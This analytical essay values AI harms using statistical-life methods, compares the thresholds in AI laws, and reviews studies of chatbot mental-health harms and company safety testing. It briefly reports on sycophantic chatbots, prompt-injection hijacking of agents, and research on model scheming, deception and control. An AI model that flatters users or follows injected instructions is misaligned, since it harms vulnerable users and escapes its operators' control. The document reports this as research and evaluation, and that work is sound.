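Suppose 1% of a population of 10 million die each year, and a clean-air rule cuts each person's risk of death by a thousandth of what it was. The rule prevents 100 of the 100,000 expected deaths, a benefit valued at $1.3 billion, even though nobody can identify anyone it saved.

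The second step needs evidence that pollution causes the deaths. EPA counted only health effects that it judged pollution to cause or be likely to cause. It left out effects on reproduction and metabolism, for instance, because it considered the evidence only suggestive. Public health groups wanted to include those effects, while advocates of deregulation wanted a stricter test. EPA's method therefore also has a cut-off, but it is based on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of an event.

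For its 2024 proposal on combustion turbines, EPA used two studies to estimate the risk of death. One followed a representative group of 1.6 million American adults, and the other used data on 68.5 million people enrolled in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The studies gave different estimates, so EPA published a low and a high figure for the benefits.

These calculations can produce large totals. When EPA tightened its main standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and yield net benefits of up to $46 billion that year. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, quote these figures from the agency's announcement.

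### What EPA changed in 2026

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, a change it announced in its economic analysis of the final turbine rule (EPA, 2026). EPA estimated how many tons of pollution the rule would prevent and described the diseases that pollution can cause, but it did not estimate how many deaths the rule would avoid.

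EPA argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected particularly to a shortcut that multiplies tons of pollution by an average health benefit per ton, because the harm from a ton depends on the weather, the chemistry of the air and how many people live nearby. It also considered the effects of pollution less certain now that the air is cleaner. The agency promised to resume the valuations once it is confident enough in its models.

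The complaint about averages is partly right, since a ton of pollution released beside a city will usually harm more people than a ton released in a desert. But this is a better reason to give a wide range than to give no figure. Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, point out that EPA had published ranges and tested its assumptions for decades. They also object that EPA kept estimating companies' costs, which are uncertain too. The analysis estimated the turbine rule's net savings for industry at $34 million to $87 million, using a 3% discount rate.

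The missing figure was probably small in this case, because EPA expected the rule to cut nitrogen oxides by at most 296 tons in 2032 compared with the existing limits, but the precedent matters more. Milford reports that EPA also left out health benefits when it finalised limits for waste incinerators and when it proposed looser controls on ethylene oxide, a carcinogen that sterilisation plants emit. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, says EPA did the same when it repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and mercury limits for coal plants.

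Researchers outside the agency have continued to make such estimates. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that a group of finalised and proposed rollbacks would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, or about 5,000 a year. Hubbell, who once led EPA's work on these methods, is an author on both the paper and the January criticism, so the two are not independent.

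EPA's guide still recommended its VSL in late January, and the other two departments updated theirs in March. But EPA is considering whether to treat pollution below the national standard separately from pollution above it. If it gave no weight to exposure below the standard, the standard would work much like a harm threshold, and the small risks that exposure poses to millions of people would not be counted. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the standard reflects a policy choice about an adequate margin of safety, and that studies have found no level below which fine particles are harmless.

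### The small-risk case in dollars

At a VSL of $13 million, removing the one-in-ten-million risk in Small risk is worth $1.30 a year to each of the chatbot's billion users, or $1.3 billion a year in total. This calculation doesn't require identifying an incident or deciding whether 100 separate deaths count as one.

The table values all four invented cases the same way. As before, the 500-death outbreak in Release and the flaw in Shared fault each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year.

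| Case | Cost if it happens | Expected cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release | $6.5 billion | $65 million |
| Shared fault | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Small risk | $1.3 billion a year | $1.3 billion |
| Slow harm | $260 million a year | $260 million |

On these assumptions, Small risk has 20 times the expected cost of Release, yet Release is the only case that clearly counts under California's SB 53. The order depends on the invented numbers. An outbreak that had the same 1% chance of happening but killed 10,000 people would have the same expected cost as Small risk.

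A dollar figure also helps people decide how much to spend on reducing a harm. A safeguard that halved the chatbot's risk would be worth $650 million a year, so it would pass a cost-benefit test at 50 cents per user but fail at $1. A harm threshold only determines whether a risk is large enough to belong to a category, so it can't distinguish a cheap remedy from an expensive one.

Cost-benefit analysis also counts good effects. If the chatbot persuaded enough people with chest pain to call an ambulance, it might save 150 lives a year while causing 100 deaths, and withdrawing it would result in 50 more deaths a year. The company would still be responsible for fixing the fault, since a better chatbot could save those 150 people without causing the deaths.

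Small risk would still not meet California's $1 billion threshold, which covers only property.

### The dollars per casualty in the AI thresholds

Dividing a law's dollar threshold by its casualty threshold gives an implied dollar value per casualty. The last column divides the dollar threshold by a VSL of $13 million to give the equivalent number of deaths. For OpenAI, the table uses the lowest reading of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions".

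| Text | People | Money | Implied dollars per casualty | Deaths worth the same as the money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | 77 |
| RAISE Act, as passed | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | 77 |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million | 15,400 |

The two state figures fall on either side of the official VSL. That may be a coincidence, since nothing in the available legislative record shows that the drafters used a VSL.

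OpenAI's figure is much higher but very imprecise. It stays at $100 million only if the number of people and the dollar amount scale by the same multiple, as with 5,000 people and $500 billion. It falls to about $22 million with 9,000 people and $200 billion, and rises to $450 million with 2,000 people and $900 billion.

An implied rate above the VSL means that financial harm has to be worse than deadly harm before it counts. At $13 million per death, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths, but OpenAI's definition would cover only the deaths. One reasonable argument for this difference is that insurance and government aid can replace lost money but not lives. But the VSL already reflects how much people would give up to avoid dying, so valuing a life at several times that amount would need a further reason. A large financial loss can also kill people indirectly, for example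 by closing hospitals.

Comparing these rates with the VSL also understates the gap, because the thresholds include serious injuries as well as deaths. Using HHS's figures, 51 injuries that each took away two years of healthy life would be valued at about $74 million. Those injuries would pass California's casualty threshold, while $900 million in property damage would not pass the dollar threshold.

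Inflation will slowly change the comparison because California's thresholds are fixed. The Department of Transportation's VSL has risen from $9.1 million to $14.2 million since 2012. If prices rose by 3% a year and real earnings grew as HHS expects, HHS's VSL would pass $20 million in about nine years and exceed the value per casualty implied by California's thresholds.

### Limits of the method

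Multiplying by the VSL works only for small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $130 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death would, by this arithmetic, pay $130,000 to avoid a one-in-100 chance and $1.3 million to avoid a one-in-ten chance, which is more money than most people have. The same arithmetic puts the cost of a pathogen that killed a tenth of Americans at more than $400 trillion, well over ten times the country's yearly output. That figure leaves out the collapse of hospitals and businesses that would follow, because the wage and survey studies measure what people will pay while society is functioning.

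Very small risks raise the opposite problem. Nobody clearly knows what removing a one-in-ten-million risk is worth, and many people would pay nothing for it. If every user said so in a survey, the VSL for this risk would be zero, but 100 users would still die each year. Using the standard VSL avoids this result by assuming that the value of removing a risk is proportional to its size. This assumption is as much a judgement about how to treat people fairly as a measurement of what they want.

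HHS assumes that the VSL rises in direct proportion to income. If an analyst applied the same rule across countries, 100 deaths among users with a tenth of American incomes would be valued at about $140 million instead of $1.4 billion. EPA avoids this within the United States by using one figure for everyone, whatever their age or income. A casualty threshold has an advantage here because it counts 51 people the same way whatever their incomes.

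Some harms, such as the damage a rigged election does to a country's institutions, involve no deaths to multiply by the value of a statistical life. People who gradually let AI systems make their decisions might also lose some of their autonomy without suffering any injury. An economist could ask what people would pay to prevent such losses, but that would require a separate study, and citizens might reject the idea that their vote is worth the price they would sell it for.

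The hardest requirement to meet for AI is an estimate of how many deaths it causes. Suppose that a billion chatbot users would have 90,000 suicides a year without the chatbot, and that the 100 extra deaths it causes are all suicides. Chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 300, so the increase would be undetectable even with perfect records of every user. Investigators would have to examine individual conversations, or run trials that measured something more common than death, such as whether users sought help. Without such evidence, the $1.3 billion figure is no more reliable than the assumed one-in-ten-million risk used to calculate it.

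### Putting a value on catastrophe

Economists have developed separate methods for disasters too large for ordinary VSL calculations. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman studied unlikely disasters whose severity has no known limit. He assumed that each further loss hurts more as people approach having nothing. If the probability of a disaster falls too slowly as its size increases, the expected loss has no upper limit, and society appears willing to give up almost everything for a slightly lower risk. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

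An analyst has to cap the worst outcome, as with the infinite-average models of disaster losses. Weitzman treated the cap as something like a VSL for civilisation. The answer can then depend heavily on the cap, which wage studies could not supply. William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the probabilities and about people's aversion to risk.

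In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck studied how to choose among several possible disasters. Their main result is that the amount society would pay to avert several disasters is not the sum of what it would pay to avert each one alone. Suppose society would give up 20% of its consumption to avert either of two catastrophes. Under a common assumption about how people value consumption, it would give up only 33% to avert both, because paying to avert one leaves it poorer and less willing to pay for the other. If averting each one cost 19%, either project would be worthwhile alone, but doing both would leave people worse off than doing neither.

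This problem nearly disappears when the costs are small. A safeguard that costs each chatbot user 50 cents barely affects what anyone can spend on preventing pandemics, so a regulator can judge it without comparing it to other uses of the money. A regulator would have to weigh expensive measures, such as a long halt to AI development, against other ways of protecting people from disaster.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021), Martin and Pindyck added deaths to their model by using VSL estimates to convert a catastrophic loss of life into an equivalent fall in consumption. They found that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of yearly consumption. This approach can give a disaster like an engineered outbreak far more weight than a chatbot's small risk, while still counting the small risk.

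## Harms that accumulate through everyday use of AI

Small risk and Slow harm are invented cases, but researchers have begun to measure similar real harms. The best evidence concerns chatbots and mental health. Trials have found small average effects over a few weeks, and doctors have recorded a few severe cases. Researchers do not yet know how many people chatbots seriously harm, or how many they help.

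### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, that is about 70,000 people in the first group and 150,000 in each of the other two, though the groups overlap.

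OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in method can greatly change the estimates. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are in crisis. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them by mistake.

Even perfect figures on users in crisis would not measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Someone who is already suicidal may turn to a chatbot, and its replies may help, make no difference or make things worse. Suppose 1.5 million of a chatbot's billion users show signs of suicidal planning. That share could be the same whether the chatbot's replies caused one extra death for every 30,000 of those users, or 50 deaths in total, or prevented the same number.

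### Psychosis in medical records

Medical records come closer to showing harm. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at one American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes described chatbot use that made their psychosis worse. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and triggered new symptoms in three who were previously healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode.

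The true number could be higher, since doctors may not ask about chatbots or write down the answer, or lower, since the researchers had doctors' notes but not the chat logs. Most of the cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But more than half of the study period also came after that release, and the study could not establish what caused the increase.

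Bergson and colleagues note that their rate is similar to OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, but the similarity means little because the figures measure different things. The medical study covered more than three years and counted patients whose chatbot use had reportedly made them worse. OpenAI counted users and messages with possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause.

Collections of individual reports can show what harms from chatbot use look like, but not how common they are among all users. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), researchers examined 185 first-hand and second-hand accounts of harm and judged that 102 involved delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because researchers have not yet established that chatbots cause the condition.

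### Dependence and wellbeing in controlled trials

Trials can separate cause from coincidence by assigning people to different chatbots at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of this kind with 981 people. The researchers, who included OpenAI employees, varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and whether the conversations were personal. They found no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

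People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on these measures. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how a chatbot's personality affects users. They had 2,028 British adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions acted warmly and sought a relationship, while others were cold and formal.

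People who used the warmer versions of the AI felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern is a possible warning sign of dependence but isn't enough to diagnose it.

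The warmer versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. The topic had a slight effect, with people who discussed emotional matters ending the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. The emotional conversations may not have done damage, though, because people who had them did no worse than a separate group who had only one conversation, while people who discussed politics did better than that group.

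*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial of chatbot flattery with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal problems with a chatbot that agreed with them, and others used a neutral one. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of people who tried three styles of chatbot preferred the agreeable one, so a company that follows its users' preferences may make this problem worse.

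Surveys can follow people for longer but are weaker evidence of cause. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. The indirect links between chatbot use and wellbeing were tiny (0.02 to 0.03 on a standardised scale), and the direct link was not statistically significant. The researchers measured current chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing in the same survey, so they could not tell which changed first.

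Folk and Dunn ran another year-long survey, of 2,149 people in four countries. They suggest that easy but shallow conversations with AI may crowd out more rewarding ones with people, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial gives some reason to doubt this, since flattery made people less satisfied with their social lives but didn't reduce the time they spent socializing.

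These averages don't rule out severe harm to a few people. If a chatbot drove one user in 100,000 into a crisis, a trial of 2,000 people would probably include no such user.

### Beliefs and skills

Kirk and colleagues also found that a month with the warmer versions made people more inclined to believe AI is conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no detectable effect. Google's manipulation studies changed people's opinions too. A researcher who calls a changed belief a harm has to explain what is wrong with the belief or with how the person came to hold it.

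These trials offer only indirect evidence about loss of skill. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 points to 10 over the month. But the researchers did not test whether people had become worse at solving their problems alone, and people can rely on a tool without losing the skill it replaces. To measure lost skill, researchers would have to test people without the AI, before and after a long period of use, and compare them with similar people who had not used it.

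### Failures that pass between systems

A harm can also build up through a cascade of AI systems, in which each system's output becomes the next one's input and a small error can grow. This differs from Shared fault, in which one flaw affects many firms separately.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a response to the supposed crisis. The employer receives a formal report about someone who was briefly stressed, even though each component may have worked as its maker intended.

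Neumann and Singh argue that auditors should test components together as well as separately. This is difficult because different companies control the components, and usually none of them can see the whole chain. The company that made the language model could not have found this problem by testing its model alone, but the employer could have tested the finished chatbot before using it.

The argument for such tests is strong, but the example is hypothetical and its harm is modest. It does not show how often cascades happen, or whether the errors usually grow or cancel out. Neumann and Singh note that one component can dampen another's effects, as when a safety filter catches a bad answer before it reaches the user.

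### The tests that OpenAI added

OpenAI was already testing its models' replies about suicide and self-harm when it published the October 2025 estimates. It then added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. These tests are outside the *Preparedness Framework*, so the framework's high harm threshold did not prevent OpenAI from adding them.

A lack of good tests may have been a bigger obstacle. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5. The tests it reported in October use more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area to measure how often the model's replies follow guidelines that outside clinicians had reviewed.

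| Area | GPT-5 before the October update | After the update |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose hard cases, so these scores do not measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The right answer can also be unclear. When clinicians rated the same replies, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

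OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes tests for danger that becomes clear only over time. A request may look harmless until the model connects it with something the user wrote earlier, perhaps in another conversation. OpenAI now has a model write short, temporary notes about serious warning signs for ChatGPT to consider later. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to other people. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown.

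These tests improve on judging one reply at a time, but they measure only what the model writes, so they cannot show whether a user felt better a month later. OpenAI may also try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where an attacker could spread a dangerous project over many innocent-looking requests.

### Lessons from social media

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents draw attention away from harms that build up through daily use. They call this "trajectory neglect". In their example, a person repeatedly asks an assistant whether an argument proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and reasonable, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same story until the person finds it hard to consider any other.

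They give three reasons why people overlook such harm. It leaves no dramatic event or dangerous answer to inspect. Its cause is uncertain, since a lonely person may use an assistant because they are lonely, become lonelier by using it, or both. The harm is also hard to measure, because researchers have to choose what to track, for how long, and what to compare it with.

Li and colleagues cite social media research as evidence that repeated feedback changes behaviour. In one study, people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online expressed more of it later. This supports the idea that harmless-looking exchanges can have a cumulative effect, though the study measured what people posted and not how angry they felt.

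Social media research gives much less support for any particular estimate of the harm. Li and colleagues cite another study, which found that social media use went with better momentary wellbeing for some adolescents, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. They accept that such findings do not establish a general causal effect, and they use social media as a guide to what researchers should investigate. They also cite evidence that AI companions can briefly relieve loneliness, so more use does not necessarily mean more harm.

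Their explanation for the neglect is plausible, but they do not measure how much attention each kind of harm receives. OpenAI's mental health tests are a partial counterexample. Kirk and colleagues note that the deaths of young users led to lawsuits and urgent changes to safeguards. A suicide has a named victim and may leave a transcript, so it can attract attention even if such deaths are very rare among users. When people become slightly less satisfied with their friends, there is no named victim or transcript to draw attention to the harm. This suggests attention may depend more on whether someone can identify a victim than on whether many people are hurt at once.

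### Could gradual harm become catastrophic?

As in Small risk, tiny effects can add up to a large total. Suppose chatbot use lowered the quality of life of 10 million people by a thousandth. Each year, they would lose a total of 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, worth about $7.3 billion at the value used by the Department of Health and Human Services. An improvement of the same size would be worth as much. The trials do not show which is closer to the truth, and none of them measured quality-adjusted life years.

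Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, arguing that gradual harm could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In this scenario, small disruptions spread through connected economic, political and military systems and make one another worse, until society is so fragile that a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most writers on existential risk instead imagine one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI.

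Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which fake media has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has weakened trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals in this scenario use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. A rule that counted only the final incident might include the shock that started the collapse but leave out the years of damage that made it possible.

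The scenario explains how such a catastrophe could happen, but Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely it is or try to work out where the critical thresholds lie. Some of the danger in the scenario comes from cyberattacks and AI-assisted biological weapons, which companies already test for. The argument's distinctive claim, that society is losing its ability to absorb shocks, would need separate evidence.

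Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose tracking a society's resilience through indicators such as medical stockpiles and the supply of cybersecurity specialists. When they tried this on Australia, they had no agreed standard for deciding whether the country was resilient enough. Repeated measurements could still show whether its resilience was rising or falling, but not whether AI was responsible.

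### Why a test before release can miss the harm

Some effects appear only after repeated use. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A company that tested only the first session would have overestimated the warm versions' appeal and missed users' growing attachment.

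Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that one bad reply can push someone into a crisis, but a chatbot can also change what a person wants and notices over several months. Tests of single replies can't detect the slower change. Problems may also appear late in a single conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites a widely reported 2023 session with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in which the disturbing material appeared only after a long exchange.

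A company could extend its tests by having another AI play the user for hundreds of sessions. This could show whether the model becomes more flattering or keeps returning to a user's fears. But as Li and colleagues point out, simulated distress does not establish what would happen to a real person.

A long human trial may end after the model it tested has been replaced. ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5 in October 2025 and GPT-5.5 Instant by May 2026. A year-long trial of GPT-5 would have ended after most users had switched to a newer model. Its results would still be useful if they concerned a feature that persists across versions, such as memory or a tendency to flatter.

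### What a longer test would need

A suitable test would follow the same people through many conversations and measure their wellbeing, relationships and reliance on the chatbot before, during and after. The first measurements are needed because people who choose to use a chatbot heavily may already differ from those who don't. The researchers would also have to track participants who quit, since the people harmed most might be the most likely to quit.

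The right comparison depends on the question. Comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one shows the effect of flattery, while comparing it with no chatbot shows the effect of the whole product. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without an assigned chatbot, but it is becoming harder to keep such groups separate from AI use. A third of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year.

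The trial also has to be large enough. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

**people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²**

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and the formula gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 0.2 requires about 400 people per group, and a difference of 0.06 requires about 4,400. Researchers need fewer people if they adjust for each person's wellbeing at the start, as Kirk and colleagues did.

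Trials need far larger groups to detect changes in rare outcomes. If nine in 100,000 people die by suicide each year and a chatbot raised that rate by a tenth, a trial would need to follow about 18 million people per group for a year to detect the increase. A smaller trial could measure suicidal thoughts or poor sleep instead, but researchers would have to judge how closely these are linked to deaths.

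Only data from after release can cover millions of people. A company could introduce a new memory feature to a random half of willing users first, then compare the two halves over several months. It could also give independent researchers controlled access to its records to check for patterns the company had missed or had little reason to publish.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They suggest matching the evidence to the product, so that a personal adviser with a long memory would need much more testing than a tool for a single task. They also warn that monitoring people for gradual harm could invade their privacy, because a company would have to keep some record of a person's most sensitive conversations to spot growing dependence. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, with users' consent, and keeping it only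 for a limited time.

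## What AI companies test, and whether the thresholds explain it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their models for many harms that no catastrophe threshold covers, such as bad advice to suicidal users. But the tests that can restrict a release mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Harm thresholds may not explain this difference, because companies chose most of these categories before any threshold became law, and companies that set no numerical threshold chose much the same ones.

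### Which tests can restrict a release

Companies describe their tests in the system cards and safety reports they publish with new models. The table draws on OpenAI's card for Astra, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It also uses *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz's review of the card for Anthropic's newest model.

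| Harm | Who tests for it | Can the result restrict a release? | Outsiders who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | All three | Yes | SecureBio (OpenAI); independent testers (Google) |
| Cyberattacks | All three | Yes | Jailbreak testers (OpenAI); independent testers (Google) |
| Loss of control or misalignment | All three | Yes, and at OpenAI it can also block internal use | UK AI Security Institute (Anthropic) |
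| Automated AI research | All three | Yes, through capability thresholds | METR (Anthropic) |
| Manipulation and influence campaigns | Anthropic and Google | At Google, through an exploratory threshold | Independent testers (Google) |
| Self-harm, mental health and child safety | Anthropic and OpenAI | No capability threshold | Clinicians (OpenAI) |
| Hijacked AI agents | Anthropic and OpenAI | No capability threshold | Gray Swan, a security company (OpenAI) |
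| Election integrity and political bias | Anthropic | No capability threshold | None in Anthropic's summary |

Cyber test results have limited who can use a model. After rating Astra Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI at first offered its most advanced cyber abilities only to a group of testers. The Next Web (2026) reported that the general version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attack works, and that businesses cannot use it until an administrator switches it on. Anthropic sells its newest model in two versions, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2 because it has strong biology and cyber safeguards, but organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

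Anthropic released Opus 5.5 despite weaker results on other harms. The model gave harmless replies to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly when the requests were about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Some of these declines were small, so Anthropic might have delayed the release over a large one.

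OpenAI tests for everyday harms without the finished product's outer safeguards, to check that the model itself meets a "safety bar". A bad enough score could presumably delay a release. Unlike High and Critical, though, the bar is not a defined level for which the company has promised safeguards in advance.

The formal capability thresholds also leave a lot to judgement. In Anthropic's biology tests, graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams had done with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 still fell short of its threshold for helping to create new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what number would have changed the decision.

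He did object to Anthropic's decision on automated AI research. In September, Anthropic had found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development. Shortly before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research about 1.9 times, and perhaps as much as three times. Anthropic decided that the new model had not crossed the relevant threshold, which is based on the pace of AI development rather than on deaths or dollars.

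None of the tests in the table estimates the kind of loss in Shared fault, where one flaw harms thousands of firms. The closest are tests of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack an AI agent. OpenAI reports that resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% with the previous model to 99.79% with Astra. These average rates don't show whether many firms would be harmed at once. If 10,000 firms each faced a different attack, a failure rate of 0.21% would mean about 21 successful attacks. If they all faced the same attack and the model always responded the same way, the attack would succeed against all of them or none.

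### What outside reviewers found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year. For its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence from before June 3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade any company got. One reviewer criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the lack of any discussion of how companies choose which risks to test.

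The reviewers also found gaps in how companies test for the most severe risks. No company had run a controlled trial with people to measure how much its flagship model would help them do something dangerous. Almost none had a fully independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI's outside testing finished only after many of its staff had begun using the model.

The harm thresholds cover biological attacks, so they cannot explain why companies skipped these trials. Cost and delay are more likely reasons. Anthropic later ran a similar test with Mythos 5.2, giving participants 16 hours to complete a task about viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. But people may misjudge what they could have done alone, so a comparison group without the model would give stronger evidence.

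The index itself leaves out harms that are hard to measure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its grades for current harms rely heavily on benchmarks and documented incidents, and probably understate the total. Its examples include AI-associated psychosis, the loss of independent thinking and the concentration of power, many of which are hard to quantify or trace to one company. The index has no casualty threshold, so such a threshold can't explain these omissions.

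Its grades also allow a rough check on whether attention to catastrophes takes attention away from everyday harms. Five of the nine companies have published safety frameworks. On the index's scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, those five average 1.8 for risk assessment and 1.5 for current harms. The other four average 0 and 1.0. Companies with frameworks do better in both areas, though their lead is much larger in risk assessment. They also include some of the richest AI developers, which can afford more testing of every kind. The grades for current harms are a loose measure of testing because they also cover privacy, watermarking and military use.

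### Why so few papers cover catastrophic risk

Published research has a very different focus from the tests that restrict releases. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers identified as AI safety research, only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about one of four topics closely tied to catastrophic risk. Fourteen were about scheming and deception by models, 11 about dangerous-capability evaluations, two about controlling untrustworthy models, and one about biological risk.

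The 1.3% figure depends heavily on how the papers were categorised. Each paper was assigned one main topic, based on its title and abstract. Papers on safeguards and on red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, were counted under other topics, although some probably deal with weapons or cyberattacks. Including them all would raise the share to 26%, which is probably too high because much of this research concerns milder misbehaviour.

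Even a more generous count would be weak evidence of how companies decide whether to release a model, because a single test that can halt a release may affect those decisions more than hundreds of papers do. A company can run the same weapons test on every new model without producing anything a conference would accept as new research. It may also keep the details secret, as OpenAI does with its scenarios for biological attacks. Academics, meanwhile, can study the internal workings of a freely available model without access to a company's unreleased one or to a secure laboratory. Research of this kind, called interpretability, accounts for 761 of the safety papers.

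The methods in these papers help explain the pattern better. About 94% of the safety papers use automated metrics, while about 1% study people and fewer than 1% use evidence from deployed systems. No conference requires a paper to address a risk to more than 50 people, yet safety researchers also rarely measure harm to actual users, which suggests that convenience matters a great deal.

According to Silva, companies' frameworks influence which evaluations researchers build, and those evaluations affect what researchers can fund and publish. If so, companies' definitions of catastrophe may have influenced the conferences too, which is a reason to doubt that academics are a fair comparison. The study also deliberately took its definition of safety from those frameworks, so it classified most research on everyday harms as AI ethics. It found 4,226 ethics papers, nearly twice as many as on safety,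 and about 10% of the ethics papers studied people.

### The categories came before the law

OpenAI chose its first tracked categories in 2023, before California's legislature passed SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53. Google DeepMind published three versions of its framework between May 2024 and September 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it cannot be the original reason for either company's choices.

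The weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control on SB 53's conduct list closely resemble the risks that companies already tracked. Legislators may have borrowed from company policies, or both groups may have listened to the same experts. In either case, the law would match the companies' tests without having caused them.

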